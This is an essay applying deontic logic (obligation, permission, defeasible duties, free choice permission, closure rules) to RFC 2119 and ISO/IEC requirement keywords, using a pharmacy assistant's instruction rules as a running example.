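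Alf Ross's letter example is a problem for this definition too, as Sven Ove Hansson showed in 1989. Suppose you ought to post a letter, but you neither post it nor burn it. "You post it or burn it" holds in every ideal situation, because you post it in all of them, and fails in the actual situation, which is sub-ideal. Both halves of the definition are satisfied, so by the definition you ought to post the letter or burn it. Libal and Pascucci avoid this with a stricter definition that requires p to fail in all the "awful" situations, not just in one sub-ideal one.

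### A duty that something else can defeat

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross argued that a promise creates a prima facie duty, which is an actual duty unless a more important one conflicts with it. If you have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and could prevent a serious accident on the way, you ought to break the promise. The promise still counts, though, and you owe it to your friend to make up for breaking it.

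On this analysis, R4 gives the assistant a duty to issue the warnings unless a stronger consideration defeats that duty. If nothing defeats it, the assistant has to give the warnings, just as it would under a MUST. The levels differ in what can defeat them, whereas weak necessity makes the requirement itself less demanding.

Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, turns a similar idea into rules for a program. Under a default, the program draws a conclusion unless its information rules that conclusion out. The standard example is that birds fly. Given that Tweety is a bird, the program concludes that Tweety flies, and it withdraws the conclusion when it receives the information that Tweety is a penguin. With R4 as a default, the program concludes that the assistant has to give the warnings until it receives a fact that defeats the duty.

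A defeasible rule behaves differently from an absolute one when someone adds a condition. Let n stand for "the assistant names a medicine", s for "its warnings are already on the patient's screen" and w for "the assistant gives the warnings". Write R4 as O(w | n), meaning that w is obligatory given n. Some logics allow a step called strengthening the antecedent, which adds a further condition to a rule:

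1. O(w | n) (R4)
2. O(w | n and s) (from 1, by strengthening)

Line 2 requires the assistant to repeat warnings that the patient has in front of her. If the company has also made an exception for this case, O(not w | n and s), line 2 contradicts it. Kjos-Hanssen notes that strengthening doesn't suit conditionals about typical circumstances, because the circumstances may no longer be typical once a condition is added. For a MUST, adding a condition is harmless and even necessary. If an assistant must not tell anyone but the patient, it must not tell anyone else on Sundays either.

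The best reason to treat SHOULD as defeasible is to separate exceptions from violations. Kjos-Hanssen observes that a duty can go unfulfilled because it applied only if other things were equal, and they were not, or because someone violated it. The logic of Carmo and Jones covers only violations. Suppose the company adds a rule that the assistant MUST report every breach of R4. Without a notion of exceptions, the assistant would have to report sensible omissions along with careless ones, and the person receiving the reports would soon stop reading them.

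Libal and Pascucci point out that ideal duties also differ from prima facie ones. Their example comes from the rules for Porto's public transport. Passengers ideally have a ticket ready before boarding, and those who don't ought to buy one immediately after boarding. This second duty isn't part of the ideal, but it can still be prima facie. Presumably a passenger who has just fainted may buy her ticket later.

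### A strict duty to weigh the reasons

Bradner's text suggests another reading, on which the strict part of a SHOULD concerns how the reader departs from it. With w as before, let v stand for "there is a valid reason to leave the warnings out" and d for "the assistant has understood and weighed the implications". R4 then amounts to:

O(w or (v and d)).

The assistant can comply by giving the warnings, in which case it doesn't have to weigh anything. If it leaves them out, it needs a valid reason and must have weighed the decision. It must always do one or the other, so the rule is a MUST that gives the assistant two options.

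The inference that caused trouble over Ross's letter is useful here. If the assistant MUST give the warnings, then Ow is true, and O(w or (v and d)) follows by inheritance. So the assistant should do whatever it must do, which agrees with McNamara's view and needs no extra axiom.

This analysis is closest to Bradner's wording, in which the reader "must" understand and weigh the implications before choosing a different course. Leiba, in *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (2017), clarified that only the capitalised keywords have the defined meanings. Bradner's "must" is in lower case, so it has only its ordinary English meaning, though that is still strong. The requirement also makes sense because, as Bradner warns, ignoring a recommendation can have subtle effects on security, which a reader who hasn't thought about them is likely to overlook.

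The drawback is that weighing is hard to observe. An inspector can see that the warnings are missing and may be able to establish that a valid reason existed, but the reply doesn't show whether the assistant considered that reason. A laxer version, O(w or d), would require only the weighing, but an assistant could then comply by thinking hard and leaving the warnings out for a terrible reason.

### A preference with a cost

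The last analysis replaces duties with penalties. A reply is penalized for each missing warning, and also for such things as length and delay, and the assistant chooses the reply with the lowest total penalty. One way to program this is with weak constraints, which add a penalty to an answer instead of rejecting it.

SHOULD works well when an assistant has to decide how much to leave out. If a patient on a small phone wants a short reply, the assistant can drop a warning about a dry mouth and keep one about internal bleeding, because leaving out the bleeding warning could do more harm. A duty to give "the warnings" doesn't by itself distinguish between them.

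The IESG's advice not to use SHOULD for a mere preference counts against this analysis, but not decisively, because the penalty for an omission can represent harm to a patient as well as the company's taste. The problem seems to be that the penalty is the same whether or not the assistant had an excuse, so the analysis can show that an omission was worthwhile but not that the assistant was entitled to it.

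### R4 in three cases

Three short conversations bring out the differences.

- **No reason to depart.** A patient asks what her new tablets are. The assistant names them and leaves out the warnings, although nothing prevents it from giving them.
- **A good reason, properly weighed.** The assistant has just given the warnings, and they are still on the patient's screen. She has asked a sensible question about one of them, and now wants to know how to spell the medicine's name. The assistant considers whether she could have missed anything, decides that she hasn't, and gives only the spelling.
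- **A good reason, never considered.** The conversation and the reply are the same, but the assistant didn't think about the warnings at all.

| Analysis | No reason | Good reason, weighed | Good reason, never considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak necessity | Acceptable, but not the best reply | Nothing wrong | Nothing wrong |
| Defeasible duty | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| Strict duty to weigh | Breach | No breach | Breach |
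| Preference with a cost | A cost, with nothing gained | A cost, but worth it | The same cost, and worth it |

The most important case is the patient with new tablets. If SHOULD expresses weak necessity, the assistant has given her an acceptable reply that could have been better. On the cost analysis, it has chosen badly but hasn't broken a rule. If R4 is meant to keep people from driving while drowsy, the company will want a stronger verdict than either, and should read its SHOULD as a defeasible duty or a duty to weigh.

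The omission that the assistant weighed is acceptable under all four analyses, but for different reasons. Under weak necessity, the facts change the ranking of replies, so the best reply no longer contains the warnings. This assumes that the ranking depends on the particular conversation. If R4 fixed one ranking for all conversations, every omission would be second best, however good the reason.

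The assistant that never considered the warnings got its reply right by luck. If the duty to give them is defeasible, there is no ground for complaint, because the reason for leaving them out defeats the duty whether or not anyone thinks of it. A program that uses default logic reaches the same result only if its data includes the fact that the warnings are on the screen. Without that fact, it will conclude that the assistant still had to give them.

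Only the strict duty to weigh counts the lucky omission as a breach. This is useful even though the patient lost nothing, because an assistant that doesn't think about warnings will also leave them out for the patient with new tablets, and the company would rather find out from a harmless case. The defeasible duty seems to be the best of the four for deciding what a particular reply ought to contain. The duty to weigh also helps the company judge whether it can rely on the assistant next time.

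### Who decides that a reason is valid

Bradner doesn't say who judges whether an exception is justified. In practice the engineer who writes the software decides, and the other parties have less recourse than they would under a MUST. A contributor to the IETF's thread wrote that anyone who ignores a MUST violates the protocol, and the systems at the other end may respond, for example by ending the connection. Departing from a SHOULD doesn't justify such a response. But customers and competitors can still test the product and complain about the engineer's decision.

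The assistant makes a separate decision in each conversation, and most of these decisions leave no trace except a missing sentence. If it names medicines in 10,000 conversations a day and misjudges 1% of them, 100 patients a day miss a warning they needed. An engineer with the same error rate would make one wrong choice in a hundred products, and someone would probably report it.

The assistant also gets many of its facts from people who want a particular answer, whereas an engineer reading a SHOULD doesn't usually have a customer supplying reasons to ignore it. "I'm a nurse, skip the warnings" may be a valid reason if it is true. If the assistant accepts whatever customers type, they decide when R4 applies, and the rule is in effect a MAY. Accepting only what it can verify would bring R4 close to a MUST.

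The company can avoid both by stating who judges and by what standard. It could write: "The assistant SHOULD give the safety warnings for each medicine it names, because a patient who misses one may come to harm. A reason to leave them out is valid only if a pharmacist who saw the conversation would accept it. A customer's claim to be a health professional is not enough." The assistant still has to apply the standard during the conversation, but a pharmacist can later read a sample of conversations and check whether it did so correctly.

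The company could also have the assistant record its reason each time it leaves out a warning. That makes the strict duty to weigh easier to check, but the recorded reason may not be why the assistant left out the warning. If the recorded reason is that the warnings are already on the screen, a better check is to run the same conversation twice, once with them there and once without. If the assistant leaves out the warnings both times, that reason probably made no difference.

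## MAY: permission and option

R5 lets the pharmacy's assistant refund up to $50. An assistant that never refunds anybody hasn't broken R5, because nobody can break a permission. If the operator wants refunds to happen, it has to write SHOULD or MUST. What R5 does achieve depends on what MAY means, and the word has at least four meanings:

| Meaning | When it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak permission | No rule forbids the act | Wishing a customer good evening |
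| Strong permission | A rule expressly allows the act | A $30 refund under R5 |
| Option | The assistant may do the act and may also omit it | Refunding $30 or declining to |
| Exception | A rule allows what another rule would otherwise forbid | A $30 refund, if the company had banned all payments to customers |

One act can fit several rows. The $30 refund is strongly permitted, and it is also weakly permitted as long as no rule prohibits it. An act can fit one row but not another when somebody adds or deletes a rule, or when the people who wrote the rules never thought of the act.

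### Silence and express permission

Von Wright distinguished weak from strong permission in *Norm and Action* (1963). An act is weakly permitted if no rule forbids it. It is strongly permitted if the authority behind the rules has also considered the act and decided to allow it. The Argentine legal theorists Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin instead defined an act as strongly permitted if a permission follows from the rules, and weakly permitted if no prohibition does.

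*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) gives an example in which one rule permits both having a cat and not having one, and no rule mentions bobcats. Cats are strongly permitted and bobcats only weakly. In terms of preferences, the rules rank having a cat and not having one equally, but contain no ranking for bobcats. Standard deontic logic can't express this difference, because Pp requires only that p be true in some ideal situation. A program that gives every unmentioned act a score of zero also loses the difference, since the bobcat then scores the same as the cat. An assistant can ask the rule-maker about an unmentioned act only if it can tell that nobody has considered it.

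Weak permission can also come from an unresolved conflict between rules. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, describe a park where one rule forbids vehicles to enter and another requires them to enter in an emergency. If nothing settles which rule is stronger, their logic derives neither the prohibition nor the obligation, so a driver in an emergency is weakly permitted to enter and weakly permitted to stay out.

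The same could happen with the woman who asks about her father's medicines, since R1 requires an answer and R2 forbids it. A program of this kind that had no way to rank the two rules would classify the disclosure as weakly permitted, though the company wrote R2 to prevent it. Whoever builds such a program should distinguish cases that no rule mentions from cases where the rules conflict, because only the absence of a rule is a reason to think that nobody objects.

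### An option, and the work it makes for others

R1 obliges the assistant to answer questions about orders. In standard deontic logic, this implies that the assistant may answer them, but it doesn't make answering optional. An option, such as Bradner's MAY, also includes permission not to act, P(not p).

The second permission matters if the company adds a rule that the assistant MUST refund any customer who received the wrong medicine. R5 is consistent with that rule if it is read as a bare Pp, but conflicts with it if read as an option, because R5 then also permits the assistant not to give the refund. An operator who only wanted to set a spending limit should say so, and should not spell out the second permission with MAY NOT, which many readers take as a prohibition.

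Bradner's definition of MAY also requires others to accommodate either choice, so an accounting program that follows it has to work whether or not the assistant makes refunds. The one exception is "the feature the option provides," so the program doesn't have to produce a refund that the assistant never made. Every system that works with the assistant has two cases to handle for each option, and ten independent options make 1,024 combinations.

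This makes MAY resemble a right, which Governatori and colleagues describe as one party's permission that creates an obligation for another. The right is limited, though, because others have to accommodate the choice but don't have to help with it. R5 as written lacks even that obligation, since it doesn't require the payment system to accept refunds from the assistant. It also gives the customer no claim to a refund.

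### Two closure rules

R1 to R7 don't mention changing the delivery address on an order. Two rules are available for such gaps:

- What is not forbidden is permitted.
- What is not permitted is forbidden.

The two rules are logically equivalent as statements, even though they look like opposites, because each is the other's contrapositive. If "permitted" means weakly permitted, both are trivial, because a weakly permitted act is one that no rule forbids. If it means strongly permitted, both are true only if the rules cover every act, which R1 to R7 do not. Alchourrón and Bulygin made this point against jurists who thought the first rule proved that the law has no gaps.

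The closure rules become useful, and different from each other, once an author adopts one to fill gaps. When an action is neither prohibited nor permitted, the first rule adds a permission and the second adds a prohibition.

| Act | First closure rule | Second closure rule |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a delivery address | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Refunding $60 to a customer with a receipt | Permitted | Forbidden |
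| Saying "good evening" | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Looking up an order to answer a question about it | Permitted | Forbidden, unless R1 implies a permission |

The $60 refund is an easy mistake to make. R5 allows refunds up to $50 but doesn't prohibit larger ones. The operator surely meant $50 as a limit, but under the first closure rule it has to state that limit explicitly: "The assistant MUST NOT refund more than $50."

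The last row is a problem for the second closure rule. The assistant can't answer a question about an order without looking up the order, which no rule permits, so a literal reading makes R1 impossible to obey. The obvious fix is to let a duty or a permission cover whatever is needed to carry it out, but how far that should extend is an old problem. Governatori and colleagues frame it in logical terms, asking whether, if a rule strongly permits one thing and a second thing follows from it, the second is strongly permitted too.

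The meanings of "permitted" and "forbidden" also don't settle which closure rule to adopt. In *Deontic Logics*, von Wright (1967) split the usual definition of permission into two claims. He found it extremely plausible that whatever is permitted is not forbidden, but doubted that whatever is not forbidden is permitted by virtue of the words alone. He connected this second claim with the legal maxim *nullum crimen sine lege*, "no crime without a law". Legal systems adopt that maxim to protect citizens from officials, and a company has no comparable reason to extend it to its software.

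Some designers do so anyway. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2017) proposes an agent that treats everything as permitted unless a norm explicitly forbids it. That works if the designers can list the harmful acts in advance. For the pharmacy, it seems better to apply the first closure rule to what the assistant says and the second to anything that moves money or changes a record. The assistant can then greet a customer without explicit permission, but it can't send someone's heart tablets to a new address until the operator has allowed it.

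### Free choice permission

Suppose the operator adds the rule "The assistant MAY refund the customer or send a replacement." Most readers would conclude that the assistant may do either. Von Wright had noticed this inference in "you may work or relax", and Hans Kamp's 1973 paper made it well known as free choice permission. Standard deontic logic doesn't support the inference, because P(p or q), meaning "p or q is permitted", can be true when q holds in no ideal situation.

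The obvious remedy is to add the missing principle, P(p or q) → (Pp and Pq). Unfortunately it permits far too much. Let r stand for "the assistant makes a refund" and d for "the assistant discloses a prescription":

1. r → (r or d) (a theorem of ordinary logic)
2. Pr → P(r or d) (from 1, by inheritance, which also holds for permission)
3. P(r or d) → (Pr and Pd) (free choice)
4. Pr → Pd (from 2 and 3)

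So R5 would permit the assistant to disclose prescriptions, and the same argument would permit any other act. A single obligation is enough for the argument, because whatever is obligatory is permitted. Von Wright derived Op → Pq in this way and noted that a contradiction follows. If p is "the assistant answers" and q is "the assistant doesn't answer", R1 permits the assistant not to answer. By the usual definition of permission, the assistant then has no obligation to answer, although R1 imposes one.

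Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, attribute the problem to step 2, not to the usual definition of permission, and note that the same derivation works in much weaker logics as long as they keep inheritance. They list two further problems. The first is that "you eat an apple or you don't" is logically equivalent to "you sell a house or you don't", so a permission for one is also a permission for the other. The second is that in many logics with free choice, a patient with stomach trouble who may eat one cookie may also eat more than one. R5 has this second problem in plain English because it permits refunds up to $50 but doesn't specify whether the limit is per order, per customer or per day. A customer who received $50 on Monday can reasonably ask for another $50 on Tuesday.

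One reply keeps the logic unchanged. Von Wright originally held that a permission for "A or B" normally goes together with a permission for each but doesn't entail it, though by 1967 he no longer thought this defence entirely successful. Schulz (2005), in *A pragmatic solution for the paradox of free choice permission*, explains why the two normally go together. Listeners assume that the speaker knows the rules and follows the maxims of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice described, such as giving enough information. An operator who knew that only refunds were allowed would have written only "refund". If a shop worker tells a colleague that the assistant may refund or replace "but I forget which", the worker plainly doesn't know the rules, so the colleague can't infer that both are allowed.

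Asher and Bonevac (2005), in *Free choice permission is strong permission*, agree that further information can defeat the inference, but they attribute the inference to the meaning of the permission itself. They read "you may work or relax" as granting a strong permission.

Governatori and Rotolo also use strong permission, and they give up step 2 for it. A rule that allows refunds doesn't expressly allow "a refund or a disclosure", so the free choice principle has nothing to split. They then restrict the principle itself, because a list of permitted acts can contain one that another rule forbids. With Ps for strong and Pw for weak permission, their version has two parts:

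- If Ps(p or q) and O(not p), then Ps(q).
- If Ps(p or q), Pw(p) and Pw(q), then Ps(p) and Ps(q).

Their example of why this is needed is a dinner at which guests may eat or talk but must not talk while eating. If free choice is unrestricted, each guest has both permissions outright, so talking is both permitted and forbidden once he starts eating. The restriction would accomplish nothing if "permitted" had its usual definition of "not forbidden", because the principle would then mean only that a guest may do what he may do.

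Governatori and Rotolo also explain why dropping free choice altogether is unsafe. In their example, a shop lets customers whose clothes don't fit exchange them, or keep them and take a refund of 10, but not both. Customers who are entitled to exchange and do so must return the original packaging. Without some free choice principle, a program can't infer a permission to exchange from "exchange or refund", so the duty to return the packaging never applies.

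Schulz's account probably explains well enough, for someone writing instructions, why readers understand "refund or replace" as they do. It is less useful for a program that has only the text of the rule, where the restricted principle is safer. The operator can make the rule clear to both people and programs by writing "The assistant MAY refund the customer. It MAY send a replacement instead. It MUST NOT do both."

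### Permission in input/output logic

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced input/output logic in 2000 for rules that are neither true nor false. Each rule is a pair (a, x), meaning "given input a, output x". For instance, R1 becomes (a customer asks about an order, the assistant answers). In the simplest version, a program uses logic to work out what follows from the circumstances, finds the rules whose inputs match, and uses logic again to work out what follows from their outputs.

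In 2003 the two applied the method to permission. Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre (2023) credit them with distinguishing a negative kind of permission from two positive kinds, static and dynamic. Let G be the obligations and prohibitions, and let E be the express permissions:

- **Negative:** x is permitted given a if G doesn't output "not x" for a. This is weak permission.
- **Static positive:** x is permitted given a if G together with a single permission from E outputs x for a.
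- **Dynamic positive:** x is permitted given a if forbidding x given a would also forbid something that is statically permitted.

Static permission covers more than the rules expressly permit. When a customer asks about an order, R1 outputs an answer and R5 adds a refund, so the assistant may do both, although no rule mentions the combination. The definition uses only one express permission at a time, so permission to refund and permission to replace don't combine into permission to do both.

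Dynamic permission limits what authors can forbid later. Suppose a narrower rule replaces R5 and says that, given a receipt, the assistant MAY make a refund. A ban on all refunds would contradict this permission because it would cover customers with receipts, so refunds are dynamically permitted with no condition attached. This is wrong as guidance for the assistant, since nobody has permitted refunds without a receipt, but it is right as a warning to the company, because a blanket ban would revoke a permission that customers may be relying on. The definition correctly leaves room for a ban on refunds without a receipt, which would revoke nothing.

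The definitions fail when a permission contradicts an existing prohibition. If the company has banned all payments to customers, then R5 and the ban together output both a refund and no refund. Everything follows from a contradiction, so everything becomes statically permitted, including disclosing prescriptions. Stolpe's *A theory of permission based on the notion of derogation* avoids this by giving express permissions priority over obligations. It cuts back the obligations until the ban on that refund no longer follows, using a technique logicians developed for giving up a belief without giving up more than necessary. Stolpe calls the resulting permission an "exemption".

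### An exception or a conflict

R3 keeps the assistant's replies under 100 words. Suppose the operator adds: "When a patient asks for a full list of side effects, the assistant MAY exceed 100 words." Let k stand for "the reply is under 100 words" and f for "the patient has asked for a full list". The rules are now Ok and P(not k | f). Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, sets out two readings of this combination, which give different results once f is true:

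| Reply | Read as a conflict | Read as an exception |
|---|---|---|
| 90 words | No violation | No violation |
| 200 words | One violation | No violation |

If the rules conflict, R3 still applies to the long list. The best outcome is a short reply, and the assistant violates R3 if it uses its permission. Under the exception reading, which Alcaraz attributes to Marek Sergot and Henry Prakken, R3 doesn't apply when f holds. Alcaraz rewrites the pair as (not f) → Ok, where "not f" means that the program can't infer f from its information. An assistant with no evidence that the patient wants a full list therefore still has to be brief.

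Besold and colleagues build their agent to treat permissions as exceptions to prohibitions. A norm that permits an act automatically takes priority over one that forbids it, and the program adds "unless the permission's condition holds" to the prohibition.

A permission that overrides a prohibition has to remain a permission. Governatori and colleagues consider a ban on U-turns at traffic lights with an exception where a sign reads "U-turn permitted". If a programmer encodes the sign as an obligation that overrides the ban, every driver at those lights has to make a U-turn. They suggest encoding it as a "defeater", a rule that can block a conclusion but can't establish one. Section 29 of Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009 has the same structure. It prohibits anyone from engaging in credit activities without a licence, with penalties that include up to two years in prison.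 A licence lifts the prohibition without obliging its holder to lend to anybody.

In the logic of Governatori and colleagues, permissions can also form a sequence, in which the second takes effect when another rule forbids what the first allows. The operator could let the assistant make a refund or, failing that, send a replacement. If the company then banned refunds on opened medicines, the assistant could still replace them. In a sequence of obligations, the second takes effect when somebody breaks the first. Nobody can break a permission, so a prohibition has to trigger the second one instead.

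When the same author writes both rules, the MAY should nearly always be read as an exception to the other rule. An operator who allows long lists of side effects doesn't want its monitoring tool to report each list as a breach of R3. Some policy engines use the term "dispensation" for a permission to omit what another rule requires. When the company writes one rule and the operator writes the MAY, the assistant should treat the two as a conflict, at least until something shows that the company gave the operator the power to make exceptions. If the operator could create an exception to any company rule by writing a MAY, it could repeal R2 with the sentence "The assistant MAY tell family members what was prescribed".

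### A MAY for something nobody forbade

If no rule forbids the assistant to mention a cheaper brand, it is hard to see what changes when the company writes "The assistant MAY mention cheaper brands". The sceptics include Alf Ross, who posed the letter puzzle. His *Directives and Norms* (1968) disputed von Wright's claim that permission can't be defined as the negation of obligation. If permission can be defined that way, permitting an act that was never forbidden adds nothing.

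Under the second closure rule, the assistant couldn't mention the brands without the sentence. Under the first, the sentence doesn't change what the assistant may do today, but it affects later rules. Governatori and colleagues point out that a strong permission makes sense even when the rules don't otherwise prohibit the permitted act, because it can keep future prohibitions from taking effect. Suppose the operator, which earns more on the expensive brands, later writes that the assistant MUST NOT mention cheaper ones. The ban would apply if the company had said nothing, but it contradicts the MAY, which comes from a higher-ranking author, so the operator has to raise the matter with the company.

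An express permission may also keep an assistant from inferring a prohibition that nobody wrote. A shop's assistant could infer that the shop would rather not lose a sale, and so not mention a cheaper brand. A sentence saying that it MAY mention cheaper brands gives it evidence against that inference, which it wouldn't have if the instructions were silent. Somebody who later shortens the instructions may still delete the sentence as redundant, since at that time the assistant has the same permissions with or without it.

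## Negated forms: MUST NOT, SHOULD NOT and MAY NOT

R5 permits refunds up to $50, so an operator who wants $50 to be the limit has to forbid larger ones. The obvious wording is "The assistant may not refund more than $50". Most people would read this as a ban, but it could also mean that the assistant might not give a larger refund. For about three years, the drafting rules for international standards gave "may not" a third meaning, that an action is not required.

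### What the "not" applies to

A "not" can negate either the act or the level of adherence, which linguists and logicians call a difference in scope. "The assistant is required not to issue a refund" negates the act and still imposes a requirement, whereas "the assistant is not required to issue a refund" negates the level and imposes none.

Let r stand for "the assistant makes a refund". S marks what SHOULD be the case, as O marks what MUST be.

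| Level | "Not" applies to | Logical form | Plain English | Rule about refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUST | the act | O(not r) | required not to | The assistant MUST NOT make refunds |
| MUST | the level | not Or | not required to | The assistant does not have to make refunds |
| SHOULD | the act | S(not r) | advised not to | The assistant SHOULD NOT make refunds |
| SHOULD | the level | not Sr | not advised to | There is no recommendation to make refunds |
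| MAY | the act | P(not r) | allowed not to | The assistant MAY decline to make refunds |
| MAY | the level | not Pr | not allowed to | The assistant has no permission to make refunds |

The six rows have only four distinct meanings. The usual definition of permission, Pp = not O(not p), makes not Pr equivalent to O(not r), and P(not r) equivalent to not Or. So "has no permission to refund" means the same as "MUST NOT refund", and "MAY decline to refund" means the same as "does not have to refund". The SHOULD rows have no equivalents in the table because no keyword means "nothing advises against it".

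The four distinct forms run from strongest to weakest:

O(not r) → S(not r) → not Sr → not Or

If "must" implies "ought", as McNamara holds, then the assistant ought not to make a forbidden refund. If the assistant ought not to make a refund, the company does not recommend making it, provided that the company never recommends both an act and its omission. And if the company does not recommend the refund, it does not require it either, because requiring an act implies recommending it.

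None of the arrows can be reversed. R6 advises against a refund without a receipt but doesn't forbid it. When a customer has a receipt and no complaint, the rules neither recommend a refund nor advise against one. If the company wrote that the assistant SHOULD refund damaged goods, it would recommend those refunds without requiring them.

The middle arrow is the least secure. When a customer without a receipt will accept nothing but a refund, the company advises against the refund under R6 but favours it under R7. The step from "forbidden" to "not required" still holds in this case, because it needs only axiom D, that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

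### The square of opposition

Without SHOULD, the forms fit into a square. Logicians drew one for necessity and possibility at least as early as the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the deontic version has the same layout:

| Obligatory: Or | Impermissible: O(not r) |
|---|---|
| **Permissible:** Pr | **Omissible:** not Or |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* lists four relations between the corners of the older square, and they carry over:

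- **Contradictories** lie on the diagonals. Exactly one of the two is true, so a refund is either obligatory or omissible.
- **Contraries** are the two upper corners. They can't both be true, but both are false when the refund is optional.
- **Subcontraries** are the two lower corners. At least one is true, and both are true when the refund is optional.
- **Implication** runs down each side. An obligatory refund is permissible, and an impermissible one is omissible.

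An option has no corner of its own, since it consists of both lower corners together.

The diagonals follow from the definition of permission alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* shows that each of the other relations is equivalent to axiom D. So if one author requires a refund and another forbids it, the top, the bottom and both sides of the square all fail. The diagonals still hold, with the odd result that the assistant is obliged to make a refund but not permitted to. A program that checks a set of rules against the square needs to test only whether anything is both obligatory and forbidden.

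### How English places the "not"

"Must not" forbids an action, while "need not" and "does not have to" make it optional. Word order can't explain the difference, because "must not" and "need not" have the same order. German speakers have particular reason to be careful, because "muss nicht" looks like "must not" but means "does not have to".

Iatridou and Zeijlstra (2013) explain the difference by classing "must" and "should" as positive polarity items, words that are not normally interpreted under a negation. "Someone" is another example, since "She didn't call someone" usually suggests that she didn't call a particular person, not that she called nobody. On their account, all modal verbs start low in the structure of the sentence. A verb that has moved up is normally interpreted in its original place, under the "not", but a positive polarity item can't be, so "must" stays outside the negation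 and "must not" means "required not to". "Have to" and "need to" can be interpreted under a negation.

The same account covers "should not", which could otherwise be read as "there is no recommendation to". Another habit of English also favours reading it as a recommendation against. People who say "I don't think the shop is open" usually mean that they think it is closed, and "I don't think you should refund this" is likewise advice against the refund. The inference from no recommendation to refund ("not Sr") to a recommendation against refunding ("S(not r)") is valid only if the speaker has a view one way or the other. It fails for a customer with a receipt and no complaint, because the company has no view about that case.

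NOT RECOMMENDED can mislead readers. Bradner defines it as a synonym of SHOULD NOT, but it looks like the absence of a recommendation. "Not required" has the same form but only removes an obligation. A company that has no preference about refunds should write MAY or leave refunds out of its rules.

"May" is ambiguous because it can express permission or possibility. In "The assistant may not refund more than $50", "not" negates the permission. In "The parcel may not arrive today", it negates the arrival, so the sentence means that the parcel might not come. "May not" can also give permission to refrain, as in "You may come or not come, as you like", but English speakers seldom use it this way without such a contrast.

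### Three treatments of MAY NOT

RFC 2119 defines MUST NOT and SHOULD NOT as whole phrases, so readers don't have to work out the scope of the negation. It doesn't define MAY NOT. An author can use MUST NOT to forbid something and MAY or OPTIONAL to make it optional.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) tried to give "may not" a meaning in their shared drafting rules. In the edition for drafts registered after 1 October 2018, they replaced "need not" with "may not", defined as "it is not required that", and disallowed "may not" for prohibitions. Under these rules, "may not" meant that an action can be omitted, although most English readers would take it to mean that the action is forbidden.

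The 2021 edition dropped the idea. It describes negative permissions as ambiguous and instructs authors either to state what they permit or to write a requirement or recommendation against the action. Menzies (2021), a production manager at the IEC, explained the change with sentences from published standards, most of which he found ambiguous or wrong. In one, certain levels "may not be omitted from the physical model". This could mean that the levels are compulsory (a prohibition), that nobody has to leave them out (the 2018 definition), or that some models might include them (a possibility).

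The edition still seems to be in use, since training slides from the Japanese standards bodies JISC/JSA (2026) cite it. But an author who copies a "may not" from an older standard has to check which edition governed it. Guides can also be out of date. *Keyword Guidelines for OASIS Specifications and Standards* (Durusau and Knight, 2021) advises authors at OASIS, a consortium that publishes open standards. Its April 2021 revision adopted the 2018 meaning of "may not", and the new ISO/IEC edition appeared in May. One of its examples, from an older standard for office documents, shows the problem with changing "need not" to "may not". The sentence "letters in a custom shape need not have the same height" is clear, but replacing "need" with "may" makes it seem to ban letters of equal height.

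In a third convention, MAY NOT has its everyday meaning of prohibition. MPAI, a standards body for AI-based data coding, uses it this way in its format for the rules of virtual worlds. Each rule contains a process, a "deontic verb" and an action, and can also include an item and a time. The verb is either May (permission), May Not (prohibition) or Must (obligation).

| Status | IETF | ISO/IEC, 2018 | ISO/IEC, 2021 | MPAI |
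|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | MUST, SHALL | shall | shall | Must |
| Impermissible | MUST NOT, SHALL NOT | shall not | shall not | May Not |
| Permissible | MAY | may | may | May |
| Omissible | no separate keyword | may not | no negative form | no verb |
| Advised against | SHOULD NOT, NOT RECOMMENDED | should not | should not | no verb |

The ISO/IEC columns lack "must" because ISO/IEC reserves that word for constraints from outside the document, such as laws of nature. For example, all fish must keep a balance of salt and water to stay healthy. A reader trained on these standards could take R2's MUST NOT as a description of privacy law rather than a rule set by the company. Durusau and Knight avoid this confusion by never allowing both vocabularies in one specification. But an assistant's instructions will mix the two if the company follows RFC 2119 and the operator pastes in a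 page from an ISO standard.

MPAI's format also has a consistency check that follows the square. A set of rules can't apply both May and May Not, or both May Not and Must, to the same process, action, item and time. It can apply both May and Must, which is consistent if May means only that the action is permitted, since whatever is obligatory is permitted. The pair would be contradictory under Bradner's MAY, which also permits omission.

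Conflicting rules can easily pass the check by accident. A rule that names no item applies to every item, so "the assistant May refund" covers opened medicines. It overlaps with a rule that the assistant May Not refund opened medicines, but the pair passes if the check is read literally, because the two rules don't concern "the same" item. The format also can't express R6, so the company would have to change its SHOULD NOT to a stricter May Not or drop the rule.

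### Reading "must" beside "MUST"

Bradner's memo described its keywords as "often capitalized", which left it unclear what an uncapitalised "must not" meant. *Non-Normative Synonyms in RFCs* (Hansen and Crocker, 2015), a draft that the IETF never adopted, treated "should not" as a keyword whether or not it was capitalised. It advised authors who wanted ordinary English to use other words, such as "ought not" or "needs to".

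Leiba's RFC 8174 limits the defined meanings to words in capitals. It also adds NOT RECOMMENDED to the list of keywords that authors copy into their documents. Bradner had defined the phrase but left it out of that list, and the IETF recorded the omission as a verified error.

Lower case doesn't make a rule optional, though. Leiba notes that much binding text contains no keywords. If the company's prompt says "you must not discuss other customers' orders", the assistant can't treat the sentence as non-binding just because R2 has capitals. It has to work out from context how strict the sentence is, whereas MUST NOT has a definition it could look up.

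In his advice on when to use the keywords, Bradner writes "MUST only" in one sentence and "must not" in the next. Under Leiba's rule, the capitalized "MUST" marks an absolute requirement and the lowercase "must not" has only its ordinary English meaning, even though Bradner offers the second sentence as an example of the first. The word "only" also implies a negation, since "MUST only do X in case Y" forbids doing X in any other case.

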